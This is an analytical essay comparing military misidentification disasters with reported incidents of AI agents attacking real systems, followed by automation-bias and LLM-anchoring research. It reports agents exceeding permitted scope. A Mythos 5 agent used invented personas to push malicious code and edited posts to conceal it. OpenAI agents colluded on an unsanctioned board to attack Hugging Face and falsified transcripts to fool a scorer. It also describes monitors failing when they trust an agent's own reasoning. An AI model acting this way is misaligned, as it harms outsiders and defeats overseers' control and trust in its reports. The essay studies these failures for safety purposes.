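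The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it going, and it then attacked an outside organisation that it described as part of the exercise. It tried to give up seven more times. These attempts are hard to reconcile with an intent to do harm, though the model almost never raised the possibility that the organisation was unrelated to the test.

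### Evidence that the targets were real

Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of each action separately, without the surrounding history, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the results as real for 1 per cent of its actions. It described them as part of the simulation for 72 per cent, and did not address whether they were real for the rest.

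It attributed evidence of the real internet to a realistic simulation. When it found a number of genuine internet domains, it called the environment "very elaborate". When security firms' automatic scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. It saw one protective measure on PyPI as a sign of the real internet, but by its next action it was again fairly confident that the internet was simulated. Soldiers in Shejaiya had reasoned similarly when they took a convincing cry for help to be a well-made lure.

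Anthropic had pointed out in July that tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear proof of a real one. This is true of any single detail, but several independent ones together can be strong evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent's instructions leave a 1 in 1,000 chance that a system is real, and that each independent sign it then sees is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Three such signs raise the chance to one half, and a fourth raises it to 91 per cent. Mythos 5 saw far more than four signs, though many were not independent. It also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for what it needed, which hardly any exercise would require.

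As evidence grew that its actions affected real systems, the model became less likely to acknowledge that they might. Researchers paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model about this possibility. It acknowledged it in up to 88 per cent of answers soon after committing to publish the package, 15 per cent by about the 250th action, and near zero when the package went out. This resembles the scenario fulfilment that the Vincennes inquiry proposed, except that the evidence was in the model's own record and the model mostly misjudged what it meant.

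The internal research model did more to check whether the internet was real. It ran tests and reasoned about the results at length, but concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. When a copy of the same model was shown that evidence out of context, it judged 66 per cent of it to point to the real internet, compared with 31 per cent in the original reasoning. When researchers later asked the model whether it had been biased, it reported at least some bias every time.

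Anthropic suggests that a model unsure whether it is in a simulation may assume it is, partly because many training environments are simulations. The Vincennes crew had a comparable history, since nearly every aircraft that US ships challenged in the Gulf was military.

### Running the decision again

Researchers can edit what a language model has seen and restart it from a chosen point in its record, which no inquiry can do with a radar operator. Anthropic ran such restarts for three of the incidents.

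| Model | What the researchers changed | Reruns in which the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Internal research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Made the real company look invented | 100% |
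| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company but was wrong about having permission to attack it. More proof that the company was real made no difference, but a notice about permission did. The model hardly ever raised the question of permission itself. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no authority. This was a careless mistake about the target's status, since a single question exposed it.

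The internal research model misidentified its target, and it stopped reliably once its reasoning contained the right answer. But it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the unedited reruns, so the restraint that Anthropic found encouraging in July may have been luck. When researchers gave it a way to end the task without penalty, it always used that option soon after losing its target.

Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. The added signs raised the share of reruns in which it flagged the target as possibly real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead just as often. If it had simply been mistaken, it should have become more cautious as its doubts grew. Yet it did abandon the original route when the evidence left no room for doubt, so it was not entirely indifferent to harm. It seems to have stopped only when it was nearly certain that it was harming somebody.

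That standard is much too high, because an agent that stops only fails a test, while a Patriot crew that waits may die. If harming a stranger is 99 times worse than failing an exercise, the agent should stop when the chance that the target is real passes 1 per cent. At one point Mythos 5 put that chance at 5 per cent, so it should have stopped. When asked why it was carrying on, it lowered its estimate to 1 to 2 per cent or less.

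These reruns begin partway through a run, after the model has already behaved badly, and another model graded most of the results. The comparisons between edited and unedited versions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### The software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm.

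In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to pressure a real maintainer of the project into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

The agent apparently misidentified the project it chose. The institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) on his blog, describes a project that the agent seemed to think was connected to its task. But when a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also planned to time a comment from a second invented person so that it would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent was deliberately creating the kind of false agreement that had arisen by accident and misled the Patriot crews near Karbala.

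This shows the agent considered that a reader could be deceived. It does not show whether the agent thought the reader was a real person, because a character in an exercise might also need persuading. AISI calls the picture "mixed" and has not established when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's later simulations suggest that an agent could believe only part of its situation was real. In 24 per cent of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. It did not say in any of the severely harmful runs that both were real.

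Task difficulty explains only part of the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents provide the clearest evidence of disregard. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the July attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

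Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the program scoring them. They hoped Hugging Face's records would reveal how that program worked. That motive made sense only if the target was the real Hugging Face, so mistaken identity is a poor explanation for the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They still joined because they thought the research into cheating would be broadly useful and because they were inclined to help their "peers".

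An agent can recognise that a company is real without considering its staff or users, and these agents' stated aims were about the scorer. But they already had enough information to stop, so more evidence about whose systems these were would probably have changed little.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to describing such agents as "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*. Her objection fits the Opus 4.7 case, where nobody had told the model where to stop, better than the Hugging Face case, where the agents recognised a limit and crossed it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI systems, thinks that similar behaviour in agents from several developers may mean it is hard to eliminate.

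### Whether the logged reasoning gives the true cause

Investigators of these incidents could read what the agents wrote at each step, whereas the Vincennes inquiry had memories collected days later. But an explanation written at the time can still be wrong. Weakening Mythos 5's stated belief that the internet was simulated did not make it less likely to go ahead, which suggests that this belief was not its reason for doing so.

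The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, and in 27 per cent when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to denying any chance of harm in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in 7 per cent.

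Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19 per cent of the actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tools detected a signal that it was real. Their output can be made up, and the company treats the result as weak evidence. It found no sign that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest, and its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

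Logs of an agent's actions can also be false. According to Wijk and colleagues, the OpenAI agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The falsifications were small and meant to fool the scorer. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their recorded reasoning.

When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 record, the program flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because it accepted the model's statements about being in a simulation. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its situation is no more independent than a second battery tracking the same false target. Removing the reasoning in every case would not work either, since the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning.

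### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It has since introduced monitors that halt a run when a model probes its confinement or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and rules for outside firms that test unreleased models. It also expanded training on impossible tasks, which rewards the model for stopping. Early versions of that training existed for Mythos 5, but the company left them out of the final model, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, a decision it now calls a mistake.

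In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which it was, so these figures are doubtful evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and now requires a reason for granting internet access. It will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the common failure was the lack of monitoring. OpenAI's experience suggests that fixes can fail. Scientific American reported that, according to the company's researchers, the agents built a new message board after OpenAI deleted the first and revoked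 their credentials.

The easiest remedy is to tell an agent plainly which systems it may touch. In July, Anthropic thought this would probably have prevented its incidents, but its later reruns suggest that the instruction becomes less effective as a run continues. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. A closed network would have kept the model away from outsiders throughout, whatever it believed them to be.

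## How the four mechanisms compare across the cases and in experiments

Investigators blamed different mechanisms in different cases, and some inquiries used none of the four terms. The ratings in this table are therefore judgements about how well the published evidence supports each mechanism. The table adds two American cases. In 1994 Air Force fighters shot down two Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, and in January 2024 soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, failed to react to a drone that killed three Americans. The table omits the F-15s over Kuwait because too little is public to rate that case.

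| Case | Expectation bias | Automation bias | Scenario fulfilment | Time pressure | Was the machine's data right? | Did anyone have the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Strong | None | Possible | Strong: a few minutes, during a gunfight | Yes | Yes, on USS Sides, 18 miles away |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Strong | Weak | Possible | Weak: nothing forced the pilots to hurry | In part: most queries got no friendly reply | Yes, on the radar aircraft controlling the flights |
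| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Weak | Strong, but the Army had trained the crew to trust the system | None known | Strong: about a minute | No, it labelled the aircraft a missile | Nobody known |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Weak | Some, with confusion over the firing mode | None known | Strong: seconds | No, it showed a missile | Nobody known |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Strong | Some: the operator trusted a misaligned display | Possible | Strong: 43 seconds | Direction wrong, speed and height probably right | Yes, the coordination centre had the flight plan |
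| Kabul, 2021 | Strong | None | Weak: confirmation bias fits better | Eight hours of watching, then two minutes | Yes, the video was accurate | In part: analysts elsewhere reportedly saw signs of children |
| Shejaiya, 2023 | Strong | None | Possible | Five days of signs, then moments | No machine made the judgement | In part: a commander thought one cry for help might be genuine |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Some | Weak | None known | Some: four minutes | Yes, it showed an unknown object | Nobody known |
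| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Strong | Some: the crew trusted faulty identification equipment | Possible | Strong: during an attack | No, friendly replies were missing | Yes, on the aircraft carrier |
| Minab school, 2026 | Weak | Strong, if the reports are right | None known | Commanders' own haste | No, the database label was years old | Yes, an analyst had noted changes in 2019 |

The Vincennes crew had correct altitudes on their screens but acted on spoken reports that contradicted them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a wrong label on their screen and accepted it. An order to trust the machine would have helped only the Vincennes crew, because the Patriot crew needed to doubt it.

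More time helps when the target will soon behave differently depending on what it is, but it isn't a general remedy either. A few more seconds would probably have saved the Tornado, because a landing aircraft has to level off and a missile doesn't. The strike cell in Kabul had eight hours, but a commuter and a bomber can both park in a courtyard, and the cell spent the time collecting ambiguous events that fitted its theory.

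In seven of the ten cases, somebody had all or part of the right answer, but it never reached the person who fired or did not persuade him. That is a reason to improve communication, but inquiries look for such people only after a disaster. People may well have doubted many correct decisions too, and we would need to count them to know how much weight dissent deserves.

### Automation bias in a flight simulator

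The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but that the monitor could be wrong.

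Across 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students using the monitor followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). They missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without a monitor missed 3 per cent of the same events.

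These figures make the monitor look worse than it was. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment. Students with the monitor responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. Those with the monitor gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong.

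The monitor therefore did more good than harm if all errors were equally bad, but it would have done net harm if each error it caused was more than about 1.8 times as bad as each error it prevented. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is far more than 1.8 times as bad as missing a gauge, so an aid can raise a crew's overall accuracy and still make them more dangerous.

Skitka also tested remedies, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. A second crew member, the word "Verify" on the screen, and an instruction that students must check every directive all failed to reduce either kind of error. Only teaching students about automation bias helped. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

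The result for pairs is directly relevant to rules that require a second person to approve a shot. However, the second student was also doing multiplication problems, and neither student risked anything by being wrong. An approver with a different source of information might have done better.

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. The researchers reminded them that five other indicators would confirm a real engine fire, then displayed a false fire warning during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, Aviation Today reported. Yet the same pilots later said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, which casts doubt on any remedy that only reminds people to check.

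In a cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That may mean a sense of responsibility improves checking, or only that careful pilots also feel responsible. The researchers noticed this pattern after the fact, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

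### Nine countries and an AI adviser

The largest experiment on identifying aircraft with an AI adviser, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. They judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After practising on five pictures with no time limit, they completed ten more rounds. In each round they gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change it.

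The advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers randomly varied whether it was correct. They described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

The predicted chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was highest, at 25 per cent, for people with a middle level of knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence. In their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people with more experience learn when to question it.

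This is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears, because a change of answer counts equally whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since in practice they got only 2.65 of five pictures right on average, barely better than chance. There is better evidence for the theory among people who had done badly in practice. Their accuracy in using the advice rose with AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. However, few people were at the top of the AI background scale, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86.

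Participants took a human analyst's advice more readily than an algorithm's when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. So people can over-rely on other people as well as on machines. The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes made a similar error, with no automation involved, when he trusted his colleagues' reports over his own console.

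Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias in nuclear-armed states may become less likely as knowledge and experience of AI grow. His survey supports this only for people whose knowledge and experience are well above the middle of the range. A force that is introducing AI tools will have many users with a little experience, so its reliance on those tools could rise before it falls. Experience may not be enough in any case, since radiologists at all levels of experience read mammograms less accurately after a decision-support system gave them a wrong recommendation.

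Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of three case studies and recommend changes to training, design and procedures. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the primary risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on it, rather than from the technology itself.

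The Patriot cases are a reason to doubt that last claim. Reliance on a machine does harm only when the machine is wrong, so the machine's error rate is multiplied by the rate at which operators accept its errors. If an aid mislabels one aircraft in 100 and its operator accepts 65 per cent of the wrong labels, the rate at which the students accepted wrong instructions, 0.65 per cent of aircraft keep a wrong label. Halving either rate halves the result. The Army could not easily have taught a crew to doubt a symbol within a minute, but it could have narrowed the criteria that produced the symbol.

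### Remembering what one expected to see

Expectation bias and scenario fulfilment are harder to test, because an experimenter has to know what people saw as well as what they reported. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had never appeared.

This makes it more plausible that some of the Vincennes crew later remembered a descent they had never seen. But it cannot explain the calls before the launch, and a false memory does not show that anyone misread a live display, which scenario fulfilment requires.

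In the US Navy's later stress research, experienced teams clung to their first assessments. This supports the general idea that people find it hard to give up a story they have accepted, which is less specific than the claim that the mind alters the numbers. Of the four mechanisms, scenario fulfilment has the weakest support as an explanation of a particular error, even though the term came from one of the best-documented inquiries.

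### What a time limit does

It is unclear whether a shortage of time itself produces wrong labels or only stops people correcting labels they already had.

In the last five rounds of the nine-country survey, participants had seven seconds to identify the aircraft, down from ten in the first five, and they changed their answers about three percentage points more often. But the later pictures also hid the aircraft's features completely rather than partly, and the harder rounds always came second. The rise could come from the shorter time, the worse pictures or tiredness. It also measures how readily people took advice, which is not the same as how often they were wrong.

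Horowitz and Kahn regarded the effect of time as well established by earlier researchers and did not try to isolate it. To isolate it, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same pictures and randomly vary the time limit, and ideally also vary the label that people start with. If time pressure only keeps people from changing that label, then as the limit gets shorter, people who start from "friend" should spare more aircraft and people who start from "enemy" should shoot more.

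The cases fit that account but cannot prove it. The operator who shot down Flight 752 had heard warnings of cruise missiles, and when nobody answered his call he acted on the label he had. Fatal errors also happened without a shortage of time, since the strike cell in Kabul and the pilots who shot down the Black Hawks both had time they did not use. A shortage of time did not always lead to a fatal error either, since the Patriot officers south of Karbala waited for better data despite an order to fire.

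### One report heard four times

When several people agree on a label, a commander has to know whether they reached it separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew gives a contact a 5 per cent chance of being hostile, or odds of 1 to 19, and then hears reports that are each five times as likely if the contact is hostile as if it is harmless. Each independent report multiplies the odds by five, but a repeated one leaves them unchanged.

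| Reports heard | Odds if all are independent | Chance that the contact is hostile | Chance if every report repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% | 5% |
| One | 5 to 19 | 21% | 21% |
| Two | 25 to 19 | 57% | 21% |
| Three | 125 to 19 | 87% | 21% |
| Four | 625 to 19 | 97% | 21% |

Real reports usually fall between these extremes. If the later speakers share most of their information with the first, and each therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, four reports give a probability of about 47 per cent.

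A useful test of whether two reports are independent is to suppose the first is wrong and ask how likely the second is to contain the same mistake. Near Karbala this was very likely, because interference could put the same false missile on several radars. Shared information may also explain why a second student didn't help in Skitka's experiment, since both students watched the same screen and heard from the same monitor.

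Double counting does not always change the decision. A commander who fires when the chance that an aircraft is hostile reaches 50 per cent would shoot at 97 per cent, the estimate if copied reports are counted as independent, but wait at 21 per cent, the estimate from one report. A commander who thinks a missed attack is nine times worse than a wrong shot would fire at anything above 10 per cent, so he would shoot after the first report even if he knew the others were copies. A better starting estimate might save the aircraft. If he knew that an airliner was due on that route and so began at 0.5 per cent, the same report would raise his estimate to only about 2.5 per cent.

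### The Black Hawks over Iraq

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, offers an alternative to all four mechanisms. He thinks shootdowns like the one in 1994 come from the way an organisation works, so explanations that consider only a pilot's thinking will miss most of the cause.

On 14 April 1994 two Black Hawk helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives over northern Iraq, where a coalition enforced a no-fly zone to protect the Kurds. About an hour after the helicopters entered the zone, two F-15s arrived to check it for hostile aircraft. An AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both the helicopters and the F-15s.

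The lead F-15 pilot detected slow, low contacts and queried their transponders. He reported them twice to the AWACS, whose crew knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, but nobody told him. He flew past once, looked through a book of silhouettes and took the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, judged that neither pilot was likely to have seen the markings at that speed, height and distance. Each pilot then shot down one helicopter, and all 26 people aboard died.

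Expectation bias fits the pilot's error well. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) reports that almost everyone involved had told the F-15 pilots that there would be no friendly helicopters in the zone. The Black Hawks also carried extra fuel tanks on their sides, which made them look more like Hinds. None of the pilots' training pictures showed those tanks, and the Army had taken the helicopter photographs from the ground.

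The pilots' confidence also rested on evidence that was much less independent than it seemed. Leveson and colleagues report that the lead pilot made five transponder checks. Three used Mode 1, and all three failed because the helicopters were still sending the Mode 1 code for flights over Turkey. The other two used the encrypted Mode 4. On the first, his display showed the correct friendly symbol for about a second before it changed, and nobody has fully explained why. When he asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Iraqi, the wingman answered "tally two", which he later testified had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

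But none of this explains why the pilots had the wrong information. The task force barred allied aircraft from entering the zone before the fighters had checked it, except for helicopter trips to the town of Zakhu. The fighter pilots didn't know about the exception. Helicopters and fighters also used different radio frequencies. Even on the same frequency, they couldn't have talked unless the F-15 pilots switched their anti-jamming radios to another mode, and the fighters' procedures didn't list Black Hawks among the aircraft that required this. Helicopter pilots testified that six months earlier they had complained about fighters locking radar on to them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters.

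Snook calls the underlying process "practical drift", in which what people do slowly moves away from what the written procedures require. Each group adapts to its own work, and the mismatch stays harmless until two groups have to work together. He concludes that the shootdown was a normal accident in a highly reliable organisation, in which people behaved much as theory would predict.

The psychological and organisational explanations are compatible, because expectation bias pushed the lead pilot towards whatever the task force had told him. If the task force had told him about the Black Hawks, the same bias would have helped him recognise them. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders began listing helicopter flight times in the daily flying orders, which was a simpler and more reliable remedy than training pilots to rely less on their expectations.

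GAO's evidence fits less well with the idea that everyone behaved as expected. The pilots were required to report unknown aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who could stop an engagement, but they did not. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's order to break off an intercept, and the director of operations had then repeated the reporting rule. Officials described a lack of discipline among the F-15 pilots and saw no reason for haste, since the helicopters threatened nobody. One official thought rivalry with F-16 pilots, who were due to arrive soon and might have claimed the kill, may have led to a rush to shoot.

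Drift could account for some of this, because a member of the Air Force's investigation board said that making the report "may not have been common practice". But none of the four mechanisms includes a wish to shoot something down, which is different from a bias in reading evidence. Critics of the Vincennes's captain suspected a similar motive. Such motives are hard to establish afterwards. The F-15 pilots testified while under investigation for negligent homicide, and the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on the tape that would have recorded his view.

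The organisational approach has its own weakness in that it rarely runs out of causes. Leveson and colleagues report that an official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes, and the military made hundreds of corrections. Such a long list is a poor guide to which change would have prevented the deaths. One way to rank the corrections is to ask whether each would have been enough by itself. By that test two short messages stand out, since the pilots could have learned that friendly helicopters were there from either the daily orders or the AWACS.

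### Naming a bias after the event

People who know that a decision ended in disaster easily see a bias behind it, as Gary Klein objected in the case of the Vincennes. Alberdi (2009), in a review of research on automation bias, argues that even the term "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of why people err with computer support, and can lead to remedies that don't work. Organisations favour training and new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

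Several inquiries are open to the charge of hindsight bias. General Said found confirmation bias in the Kabul strike after learning that the driver was innocent. If the car had contained a bomb, the same inferences would probably have earned the analysts praise for their patience. Hawley made the same complaint about the Army board that wanted to reprimand Patriot's tactical director.

This objection doesn't apply to two of the experiments, because the standard of good judgement came before the outcome. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, so following the monitor against a gauge was an error whatever happened next. The airline pilots stated their own standard on the questionnaire after they had already broken it.

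For a real case, the fair equivalent is to ask what the people involved could have known and done at the time. The Kabul analysts had hours to ask how common such errands were and whose office the car was visiting, so their reasoning would have been weak even if the car had held a bomb. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing to check the label against, so calling their decision biased depends much more on knowing the outcome.

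Inquiries would also do better to study crews who made similar judgements and were right. If nine in ten crews who relied on the same signs had correctly identified an attacker, the tenth crew's mistake may have been bad luck rather than bad judgement, but an inquiry that examined only that crew could not tell which.

### The drone that hit Tower 22

Soldiers also die when a real threat goes unrecognised. On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders. It killed Sergeants William Rivers, Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett and wounded more than 70 others.

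The next day two unnamed American officials said that troops might have confused the drone with an American one returning to the base at the same time, and so had not tried to shoot it down (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, Associated Press). On that account, the troops at Tower 22 made the opposite error to the one in the Tornado shootdown, mistaking an enemy aircraft for a friendly one. Within about a week, however, an initial military assessment had found that the drone probably escaped detection, perhaps because it flew low (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*).

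The Army's full investigation did not exactly support either version. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a heavily redacted copy of more than 4,500 pages. At 5:30 a.m. the soldiers in the operations centre were watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later their screen showed an unknown object coming from the south, but the crew and their camera were still following the friendly drone as it landed. The attacking drone hit at 5:35.

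On this evidence, nobody decided that the attacker was friendly. The radar detected it, but the crew never assessed it. The soldiers told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens, and described two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The early reports were right that the returning drone played a part, but it seems to have distracted the crew from the unknown track rather than led them to mistake that track for the returning drone.

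This was a failure to look, even though the crew had received a report about 90 minutes earlier that militias on social media were discussing an attack, and the base's second-in-command had told them to stay vigilant. The investigators blamed poor training, exhaustion, confusion about who was responsible for what, and a night crew under an enlisted leader who "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The crew's radars could not distinguish drones from other objects. The Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight and assigned more leaders to the base.

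Army Central, the command that oversees operations in the region, had made the crew's job harder. Four months before the attack, it had refused the base a system that could shoot drones down, because the only one available was needed for training in the United States. It had also refused a better radar. The investigators faulted the leaders at Tower 22 for underestimating the risk, but Army Central had misjudged it too.

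Under the Gulf rule of 1988, crews treated unknown tracks from Iran as enemies. That default might have let the soldiers at Tower 22 react in time, but it also helped to kill 290 people on Iran Air 655. A wrong reaction would have done far less harm at Tower 22, where the useful reaction was an alarm that sent people to their bunkers.

The rule for weighing two errors gives different thresholds for warning and firing. If failing to warn sleeping soldiers of a real attack is 1,000 times worse than waking them for nothing, the crew should sound the alarm whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.1 per cent. The chance was surely higher than that when an unknown object headed for the base on a night with a specific warning. The threshold would rise if frequent false alarms led people to ignore them. A crew can still be quick to warn and slow to fire if its orders treat these as separate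 decisions and let the person on watch sound the alarm without approval.

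## Which mechanisms carry over to AI agents

The crews in these cases misjudged whether somebody was a protected person. An AI agent that can delete accounts, contact strangers or choose targets has to make a version of the same judgement, where a protected person is anyone its instructions or the law forbid it to harm. Language models show behaviour that resembles expectation bias, automation bias and scenario fulfilment, and time pressure affects them in a different form. But nearly all the evidence comes from experiments on facts, prices, sums and files, so applying any of it to judgements about people is an inference.

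The closest direct test is *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark that compares language models' targeting choices with the law of armed conflict and with a US military measure of acceptable civilian harm. It scores the choices but doesn't explain how a model came to mislabel someone.

*PROVISO* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop, in which the model proposes each action from a history of what it has read and done. A wrong label that enters this history early can therefore influence every later judgement.

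### An early hypothesis

The simplest test of expectation in language models is for anchoring, in which an arbitrary first number pulls later estimates towards it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports mostly positive anchoring effects in six open-source models, with large differences between the models.

Researchers disagree about whether stronger models anchor less. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found less anchoring in simulated price negotiations among reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. But *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when researchers told them to ignore the anchor. Earlier work cited in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that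 models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and give way when they are unsure, even if they are right. If that holds for identification, an agent would be most suggestible when the evidence about a person is ambiguous.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models in a setting closer to an investigation. Each model had a search tool, a limited number of steps, and a small collection of documents about invented people and events, so it could not answer from memory. In one test, they swapped the order of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and one the wrong answer. Putting the misleading document first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the models received all the evidence at the start, order made no detectable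 difference for nine of the ten. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that an agent is easier to mislead when it chooses what to read next than when it has all the evidence at once.

In another test, the user named a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Nine models gave usable results:

| Model | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Where the contrary evidence dropped out |
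|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | The model's searches found it less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | The model's searches found it less often |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | The model usually found it but opened it less often |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | Mostly after the model had opened it |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | Mostly after the model had opened it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | Mostly after the model had opened it |
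| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | |

The Kabul strike cell made errors both in what it looked up and in how it interpreted what it saw. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) draws the same distinction between choosing evidence and interpreting it. A remedy for one kind of error may not help with the other.

The effect isn't always a bias, since a user's guess is usually some evidence, and correct guesses generally improved the models' accuracy. Luna's searches may also have favoured the wrong answer because the model typed the suggested name into a keyword search. The results for three Claude models show that the weakness is not inevitable, at least on short, clean documents. None of these experiments changed a default label from "unknown, assumed enemy" to "unknown", which would be the closest test of the 1988 Gulf rule.

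### Labels from tools and claims from users

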